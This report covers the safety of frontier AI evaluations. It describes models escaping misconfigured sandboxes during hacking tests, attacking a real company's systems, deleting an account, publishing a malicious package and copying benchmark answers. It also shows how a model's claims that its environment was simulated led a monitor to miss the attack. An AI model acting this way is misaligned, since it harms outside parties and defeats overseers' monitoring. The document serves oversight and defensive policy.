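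METR may be able to check some of this. Its agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

Smaller organisations could struggle to run such a search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could search on this scale. The article also points out that a company has a duty to report an incident only once it knows about it. A tester that keeps poor records may therefore have less to report than one that searches carefully.

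Anthropic also ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations. Where staff had used the company's sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach external resources. Like Irregular, however, Anthropic had set up some test environments incorrectly. It found several misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### Anthropic's practices for partners

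On 31 August, Anthropic asked its partners to adopt practices that respond fairly directly to the summer's failures. The most important is to run hacking tests without internet access by default. This would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents and, as far as the published accounts show, the OpenAI case at Irregular. At UK AISI, someone would at least have had to justify the connection before opening it. The default would not have stopped the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face, because they escaped from a closed sandbox through an unknown flaw. Anthropic also asked partners to have the model attack the sandbox beforehand, which is better suited to that problem.

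The check before every evaluation is meant to catch a network that people wrongly believe is closed. In the Opus 4.7 environment, a single attempt to connect to an outside address would have exposed the mistake. The Mythos 5 case might have been harder to catch, since that model got online using credentials it found inside the exercise. A simple connection test could have failed to connect and falsely reassured the tester, whereas a supervised escape attempt might have found the route. Anthropic asks for the check once per evaluation, which can consist of thousands of runs, so a tester could still miss a setting that changes partway through. Repeating the connection test before each run would take little effort.

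Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg on 3 November that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and that the company corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). His statement suggests a setup error rather than a connection opened deliberately for another test, though it is the company's own account. If the repair took a day, nearly all of the months-long delay came before the company noticed the problem.

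Confirming that a task is solvable can reduce the risk that a model gets stuck and oversteps its limits. It might have helped with the unreleased research model, which scanned thousands of outside systems after failing to reach its target, and with the UK AISI runs in which a faulty prompt made the task look impossible. Anthropic later tested its models on simulated tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in about 60%, but the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

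The January incident shows a limit of this practice. The task appears to have been solvable at the start, but Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model then tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the quit command from working. It tried seven more times before the run ended. To prevent a repeat, a tester would also need to check that the quit command works.

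Stating the test's scope as an instruction would have filled the gap in Anthropic's prompts, which named no permitted targets, and in UK AISI's, which set no rules for using the internet. Experiments on the Opus 4.7 transcript support this approach. When researchers re-ran it from points during the attack, the model took some action against the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old only lowered the rate to 67%. A notice on the target system forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and a forceful prohibition in the user's instructions lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so the missing information was that it had no permission. However, these re-runs were short, and the effect of a similar reminder on Mythos 5 weakened within a few turns.

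Live monitoring addresses the slow detection in all these cases. Most runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted long enough for a person to intervene, but the worst damage could come quickly. In the Opus 4.7 transcript, the model downloaded every user's email address within 50 actions of finding the real company and deleted an account within 100. A review the next morning would have been much better than one three months later, but it would not have saved the account.

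Anthropic has resumed external hacking evaluations with these practices in place and says it also follows them internally. It asked partners to commit to them, but its post describes no way to check that partners do what they committed to. Without such a check, a partner that skips the connection test but happens to have a closed network will look the same as one that ran the test.

### What the other organisations have changed

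OpenAI promised in August to review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping rules and incident notices. OpenAI planned to bring together government institutes, independent testers and other developers but did not commit to publishing the results.

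Irregular promised a white paper on running hacking evaluations securely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The Record noted in August that Irregular had given no publication date, and the paper does not appear to be available as of early December. Irregular says it is expanding manual review, has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and plans to share transcripts under rules agreed in advance. These steps would help, but so far outsiders have only the company's description of them.

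UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the July incident and resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then, it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority. The institute calls this the first phase of the work.

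### How well the monitors work

Anthropic has published the most detailed test of monitors so far. It replayed the first three incidents to several systems, including "auto mode", a classifier from its coding product that blocks dangerous actions, and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Unreleased research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
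| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Incident flagged, but probably only because the model described the harm |
| New live monitor | "Reliably" caught, no figure | "Reliably" caught, no figure | "Reliably" caught, no figure |

Auto mode may have scored low on the research model because it was instructed not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise. This run looked unusually like a normal exercise, so the classifier let most of it through. Without such an exception, a monitor flags permitted attacks, but the exception can make it miss forbidden attacks that look similar.

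The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. For the research model, though, the reasoning revealed the incident. Testers would probably do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, although this would produce more false alarms.

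Anthropic says its new live monitor catches these incidents "reliably". This claim matters most for future tests, but it is the hardest to check. Anthropic built the monitor after the incidents and then tested it on them, so the results are little evidence of how well it would catch other kinds of attack. Even if the monitor caught all seven known runs, and those runs were a random sample of possible breaches, it could still miss up to about a third of breaches (at 95% confidence). Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary hacking tests, which is needed to judge the monitor because one that stopped every run would also catch every incident.

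The only evidence for UK AISI's real-time monitoring and Irregular's improved monitoring also comes from those organisations' own statements. None of these organisations, nor OpenAI, appears to have published both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for a live monitor in hacking tests. They could measure both using breaches from UK AISI's simulated scenario, in which one model often attacked targets outside its scope, and harmless examples from ordinary runs that people have checked. According to The Vanguard USA, the American agencies already recommend that operators have both people and AI systems attack the monitors, and that outside auditors assess the detection methods.

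A closed network makes monitoring much easier. If the sandbox is supposed to connect only to the model, any other outgoing connection is a warning sign, and the monitor does not have to judge whether an attack is legitimate. The monitor should check network logs rather than transcripts, which often mention web addresses that the model never contacted. If a tester allows general internet access, the monitor has to judge each connection by its purpose and faces the base-rate problem again.

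### Configuration records

Anthropic's search would have been easier if every transcript had included a reliable record of whether the run could reach the internet. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes keeping a dated record for every run. It would list the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, and the model and safeguards used. It would also show whether the run shared infrastructure with other clients and where the tester keeps the evidence.

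The phrase "actually in force" is essential because Irregular's environment was supposed to be isolated, and a record copied from the plan would have wrongly described it as isolated. The tester should record a measurement, such as the result of trying to connect to an outside address. If that result had been on file for each run, Anthropic could have found the exposed runs with a database query and might not have missed any.

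SC Media's commentary also proposes two contract terms. The first would require a tester to notify a client of any serious fault in an environment that the client's runs used, even if another client's test revealed it. Ordinary incident clauses often cover only harm in the client's own engagement. The second would let the client have the tester compare the client's old runs with the faulty configuration and report which ones were affected. Anthropic alerted the tester Irregular, which then alerted OpenAI, all within two days, but smaller clients may not get such prompt attention without a contractual right.

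Both terms depend on the tester keeping the records long enough. The commentary warns that logs expire and that the team running a test may be separate from the team that maintains its environment. Irregular has separately said it will create a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with customers. That should reduce misunderstandings before a test, but clients would still need a right to have old runs re-examined when a fault emerges later. Records also help only with faults that someone has identified. The tester usually writes the records, so a dishonest one could record a connection test that never took place.

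### The dispute over realism and isolation

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may misrepresent the threat. UK AISI let its agents fetch tools for a similar reason. If a model fails an isolated test only because it could not download a common program, its developer may underestimate its danger and release it with weak safeguards. That mistake could harm far more people than a test that goes wrong.

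In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). If organisations later connect a model, the signatories want them to weigh what they permit it to do against how poorly anyone can predict its behaviour. They also call for international containment standards and public records of failures. CyberScoop reports that cybersecurity specialists say the companies failed to design their sandboxes securely.

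Internet access can also make a test less accurate. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a sandbox based on UK AISI's testing framework and copied evaluation answers from GitHub. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the problems itself. Real attackers can also search the internet, but they usually can't find a ready-made solution for breaking into their target's network.

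Anthropic allows exceptions to its no-internet default. When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether the tester can reliably detect and stop runs that leave the agreed scope. The condition is sensible, but without published error rates, outsiders cannot tell what counts as "reliably".

Testers can recover some of the realism without giving a model free use of the internet by permitting connections only to approved addresses, as the American agencies suggest. But the worst conduct in the UK AISI test took place largely on GitHub, and Mythos 5 published its malicious package on the main registry for Python code. A tester might well approve both sites, because hackers normally fetch tools there. The tester would then also have to restrict what the model can do on them, for example by offering read-only copies, so that the model could download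 programs but not upload them or write to strangers.

A read-only copy would not work for every test. Some attacks depend on registering accounts, renting servers or deceiving people, and testers can study those only in a simulation or with the participants' consent. A simulation may also be less convincing to the model. But neither Irregular nor UK AISI appears to have published a comparison of the same model on the same task with and without internet access, so outsiders cannot tell how much isolation reduces realism. Open access is documented to have harmed people who had not agreed to take part. Until someone measures the loss of realism, the case for isolation as the default is stronger, and testers who want a connection should have to show what they would learn from it that they could not learn from a closed test.

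## Leaks, confidential access and trials of information controls

Isolating a test keeps the model away from outsiders but doesn't limit what the tester's staff know, copy or pass on, so information controls have to do that. There is less public evidence about these controls than about containment, partly because someone who describes a secret design to a friend usually leaves no record, whereas a model's attack on a real website leaves a log.

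### What testers hold

A tester may have access to a model that the public can't use, sometimes in a helpful-only version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only version for a cyberattack. Testers who can fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of their choice) or study its safeguard classifiers also learn ways to get round the safeguards. An attacker could use these methods on the released product until the developer blocks them.

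Trade secrets can leak through fairly ordinary test data. Some testers receive log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. With enough of these numbers, a tester may be able to work out hidden details of the model's size and architecture without seeing a design document.

Some testers may also need a stock of exploits. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save the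 money but bring back the containment problem.

This material can leak in several ways. Thieves can break into the tester's systems, and a careless employee can share a password. Somebody may also disclose a secret on purpose, for money or out of conviction. A tester who works for several developers may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another, for example by suggesting a fix that a previous client invented.

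### The public cases

In November 2024, some artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put a tool online that let anyone use the unreleased model. They were protesting what they regarded as unpaid work for OpenAI's publicity. OpenAI suspended early access within hours. This was enough to stop the leak because the artists had shared their access, not the model itself.

A more serious case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly combined that member's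 credentials with details from a data breach at another company to guess where the model was.

Screenshots and a live demonstration supported Bloomberg's account, so outsiders very probably did reach the model. How they did so is less certain, because Bloomberg relied largely on one anonymous source for that part and other outlets mostly repeat its account. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating and said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor. No outcome of the investigation appears to be public.

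The group still had access when the story appeared (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*), so any monitoring had failed to stop it. Its members reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice and asked for harmless things such as websites. If the account is right, this is the clearest public example of someone at a tester knowingly breaking a condition, although nothing suggests the employer knew.

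The data breach was at Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports an alleged theft of around four terabytes and says Meta paused its contracts with the company. The thieves got in through an open-source tool that Mercor used. Mercor was not acting as a safety tester, but the stolen data revealed how Anthropic named and located its models, which apparently helped unauthorized users find one in a different vendor's environment. A developer that checks only its testers' security would miss the risk of leaks through other contractors.

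David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the authorised companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A leak can be likely even if almost all of them are trustworthy. If 2,000 people had access and each independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. With 20 people, it would be about 2%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but a small testing team probably adds little to the risk of a leak if the developer has already shared the model widely.

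Very few other cases are public, and none of the known ones shows a tester carrying secrets between clients. This is not very reassuring, because such a transfer would leave hardly any trace and developers have little reason to announce a leak. The Sora artists publicised their own leak, and a journalist found the Mythos case. If a leaker stayed hidden and no journalist heard about the leak, it would probably not appear in the public record.

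### Graded access and physical controls

The simplest way to limit leaks is to give testers less access. Charnock and colleagues' January paper proposes three access levels, which cover both the model and information about it.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
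| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

A tester with less access has less to leak but is more likely to miss a danger. Developers can reduce this conflict by giving testers an interface with selected tools for studying the model's internals, while keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on their own servers. Testers may also have little time. The testing organisation Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Testers also told Axios that they often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they may run out of queries before they have tried all their ideas.

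Once the developer has settled the level, it has to decide who gets access. It can screen the tester's staff and have them sign confidentiality agreements. During the test, staff can use temporary accounts that expire automatically and open only the files their role requires. A log records who opened which file and what they did with it. The developer can also divide sensitive tasks among several people so that no single account exposes everything.

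Testers can read the most sensitive documents in a dedicated room on the developer's premises, with an escort and without connecting their own devices to the wireless network. Developers can also use a data vault, a platform they control where testers can open documents but not download them. When the work ends, the developer can check what the testers take away. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also suggest contractual cooling-off periods, which could stop a tester from going straight from one developer to its rival.

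Other industries use many of these controls routinely, which is a fair reason to expect them to help, but nobody appears to have measured how much they reduce leaks by AI testers. They protect files much better than they protect what testers remember. Cooling-off periods also limit where people can work, which is a drawback in a field with few qualified people.

If a retention limit makes a tester delete everything a month after the test, thieves have less to steal, but nobody can search the transcripts if a fault emerges much later, as it did with Anthropic's January incident. To solve this, the developer could keep the full record while the tester keeps only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the files. If the developer later altered the record, the fingerprint would no longer match.

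### Tiered reports

Testers can also limit what can leak by writing different reports for different readers. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard. The developer needs the exact prompt to fix the flaw. A regulator mainly needs to know how hard the prompt was to find, what it made possible and whether the fix worked. The public can learn that the safeguard failed without learning how to repeat the attack.

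The September paper by Charnock and colleagues sets out four options for the public version, ranging from no information to a detailed report. It recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would review each one before publication and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The tester would say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or a similar body, and to the government if that failed.

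Readers of the public version still can't tell whether a redacted passage hides an attack method or something embarrassing. After a pilot at OpenAI, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The redactions may have been proper, but outsiders can't check. A regulator that routinely received the unredacted report could compare the two versions, and being able to check would matter more than knowing it might be deceived. The regulator could also leak the secrets, so it would need the same controls as the testers.

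### Trials of secure enclaves and cryptographic proof

Some technical controls let two parties run a test without trusting each other with their secrets. One such control is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. Before anyone sends data into it, the hardware issues a signed statement identifying the program inside. This step, called attestation, lets each party confirm that the enclave is running the agreed code.

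MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini model in an enclave at Google. Both sides approved the code before AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's encrypted model weights entered the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google never saw the questions, so it couldn't train a later model to answer them, and AVERI never saw the weights.

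The trial is good evidence that the method can work on a major commercial model. It reveals little about the model's safety, because AVERI reported its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a score. The quantitative part was also small. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation for harmful content in a Singaporean context, using its own private prompts.

A hacking test would be much harder to run this way. The model would need tools and a simulated network, and attestation would have to cover those machines too to show that the sandbox was set up as agreed. Hiding the prompts from the developer also hides misuse by the tester. For a helpful-only model, the developer and tester would probably need to put a monitor inside the enclave and agree in advance on what it could report.

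The computation and effort that privacy-preserving tools require are another obstacle. Charnock and colleagues noted in January that enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time. They concluded that privacy-preserving tools in general probably had to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before testers could rely on them at scale.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. After the test, it produces a mathematical proof that a model with those weights gave the stated answers to the questions. A tester can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. No trial on a leading commercial model appears to be public.

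Either method could expose a tester that reported a run that never took place. It could also expose a developer that supplied a safer model for testing than the one it later released, but only if somebody compares the tested weights with the released ones. A dishonest tester could still run a test repeatedly and report only the most convenient result. To prevent that, testers would have to register their planned runs beforehand and account for all of them. Verifying that a test was run as reported also doesn't show that it measured the right things.

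### The case for testing from inside

Charnock and colleagues argue in their September paper that embedded assessments can be both deeper and more secure than tests from outside. On security, they argue that sensitive systems stay where they are and the tester comes to them, so the developer can supervise the work and control what leaves. The tester can also question staff, look at live systems and follow up surprising results immediately. Some questions are hard to answer any other way. For example, a tester who can only query a model can't find out whether anyone at the company reads the alarms from its monitoring system.

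METR provided the first example in March 2026, well before the Accenture partnership that NPR described as the first of its kind. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. That visit was more limited, as the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

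These cases support the claim about depth better than the claim about security. The paper itself accepts that people inside a company come across more secrets, sometimes by accident. Embedding probably makes it harder for testers to steal files or model weights, but easier for them to leave knowing confidential plans. Whether that is safer overall depends on what the developer most needs to protect. A test of hacking skill may need little besides the model, in which case an embedded tester would see many secrets that the test doesn't require.

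Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object that embedding testers inside a developer makes evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. Developers already largely control what testers assess, who does the work and what the public learns. Embedded testers may come to put the company's needs ahead of those of the businesses and people who use its products. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." An embedded tester arguably has more to lose than an outside one, since it has greater access and the developer can decline to renew it.

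The September paper offers a partial answer: the two sides would agree the terms in advance, the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any information, and the tester would keep editorial control. The objection would be much weaker under these terms, but they apply only if the developer accepts them. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", yet told its employees not to share some categories of information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. Competitors would certainly like to have those architectures. But a model's architecture can also determine how much of its reasoning people can read, and some monitors depend on that reasoning.

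The objection is a good reason to keep running outside tests alongside embedded ones, but a weaker reason to refuse the access, given what one person found in three weeks at Anthropic.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three had argued for closer cooperation with outside safety researchers.

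The dispute began with a suspected leak. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation. Its security staff named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, Balesni told the Journal. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help with the Hugging Face logs. He denies giving confidential information to The Information, and no public evidence shows that he did.

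The security team asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set the messages to disappear. OpenAI fired all three about a week later.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He also told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he had removed company secrets from the version he shared.

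Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. METR declined to comment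 on the dismissals.

Parts of both accounts could be true. OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers of mishandling information "outside established company procedures", according to a Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi. A person can break a rule about which channels to use without revealing a secret. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They protect a conversation from anyone who later steals the phone, but they also destroy the record that could have cleared him. OpenAI has published no specific example of what the researchers disclosed, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or used it as a pretext.

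In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The effect on testing could be serious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. This is secondhand, but the fear would be understandable. Embedded testers rely on employees to tell them things that aren't in the files, such as whether somebody knew that a safeguard was off. Employees who are unsure which conversations are allowed will probably say less than the rules permit.

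On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. All three former employees criticised the arrangements as a retreat from the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports their view that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The blogger welcomes the agreements but agrees that they fall short of the pledge, since the testers cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people.

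Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how their staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction by instructing employees to share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category. A company could also set up an approved channel that keeps the messages, and appoint someone to answer questions about doubtful cases. If an employer then accused someone of telling a tester too much, both sides could refer to the same rule and record.

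## What contracts and disclosures show about conflicts of interest

Clear rules would make it easier for employees to talk to testers, but the testers must also be willing to publish what they hear. Several kinds of ties could make them less willing. Contracts, funding disclosures and company announcements document many of these ties.

### How testers are tied to developers

A tester may be paid by the company it tests. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says the urgency of the work justifies this, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. OpenAI pays its testers in money or subsidised computing power and never ties payment to favourable results, according to a summary of its policy by the marketing firm Stan Ventures.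 That rule prevents bonuses for favourable results, but OpenAI can still hire a different tester after unfavourable ones.

The hope of being hired again can influence a tester even when the fee is fixed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. An unpaid tester can have a similar problem. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit is taking no fee for its six weeks at the company. But the two organisations intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating the terms of the second assessment while it writes its first report.

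Shareholdings can tie testers to developers in either direction. Ian Hogarth, who in 2023 became chair of the taskforce that turned into UK AISI, had invested in Anthropic and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build AI models. In 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, CAISSI's partner on the chemistry test. A takeover offer can have a similar effect. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its owners still know that a company Goodfire assesses may be willing to buy them out.

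People also move between testers and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' own staff. Movement from developers to testers is useful as well as risky, because former employees know where to look for problems. Movement the other way is probably more worrying, because a tester who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to please it before anyone can see the connection.

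A tester that refuses developers' money may still share donors or investors with them. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both can be true, since a person can own Anthropic shares without being an executive there. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR would answer Sacks better by listing its large donors and their holdings in AI companies than by giving a general assurance.

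Only developers can give access to unreleased models, so testers funded by donations still depend on them. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with these models and the free computing power it receives give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Changing how testers are funded would not remove this incentive as long as developers can refuse access.

Government institutes also depend on developers for access. UK AISI and its American counterpart don't charge developers, but both answer to politicians who have other business with the same companies. In 2025, the ministry that houses UK AISI signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their AI in public services. A minister who promoted such a deal may not welcome an alarming report on the company's next model. There is no public evidence that a minister has asked UK AISI to soften a report.

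The clearest commercial conflict arises when a tester has other business with the developer. In December 2025, Accenture agreed to form a joint business group with Anthropic and have about 30,000 of its own staff trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Nine months later, it became Anthropic's evaluator. Accenture's consultants therefore help sell the product that its evaluators test. A separate unit, Faculty, leads the evaluations, but it is unclear what barrier, if any, separates it from the sales business. NPR found that the two companies did not address the conflict in their press releases.

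On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture would almost certainly not meet.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about a tester's funding, now almost two years old, concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the non-profit research group Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems secret because a developer could otherwise train a model on them, which would make the model's score a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

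Epoch presented its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned only afterwards that OpenAI, one of the companies the test would rank, was paying for it. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six significant contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of the six were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known. They were a small share of the contributors and not a random sample, but their complaint does not depend on how many others share it.

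Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the group had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch then promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It kept about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so it could check later scores independently.

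When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the FrontierMath problems, less than OpenAI had reported. The gap is weak evidence of misconduct because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath or that Epoch adjusted anything to please OpenAI.

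The contract did the most damage in this case because its secrecy clause kept Epoch from disclosing the conflict at the start. If Epoch had disclosed it then, mathematicians could have taken it into account when deciding whether to contribute, and readers could have done so when deciding how much to trust the 25% result.

### The terms of recent engagements

More testers now publish the conditions of their work. In June, METR (2026) attached a note on independence to its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR disclosed the same requirement in its August 2025 report on GPT-5.

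| Engagement | Who pays | Access | Time allowed | Who approves publication | What the developer withheld or may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reports on GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR, with free use of the model | The model and its reasoning; for GPT-5.6 Sol, also a "railfree" version | Not in METR's list of what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal teams | Unknown |
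| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face inquiry (2026) | No payment from OpenAI to METR | Records of the agents' activity | Six days on site | Unknown | Queries to the model; direct access to infrastructure data |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot (2026) | Unknown for Redwood; METR takes no company funding | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 21 July to 11 August | The testers, subject to OpenAI's right to redact | The full 61-page report; any redactions, which the testers could not disclose |
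| Apollo Research at OpenAI (November 2026) | Unknown | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Four months | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions | Material that is confidential, a security risk or technically infeasible to share |
| METR at OpenAI (November 2026) | METR takes no company funding | Records and versions of the model from one large training run | Unknown | Unknown | The broader survey that METR had proposed |
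| Transluce at OpenAI (November 2026) | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions | Public results on internal-only models |
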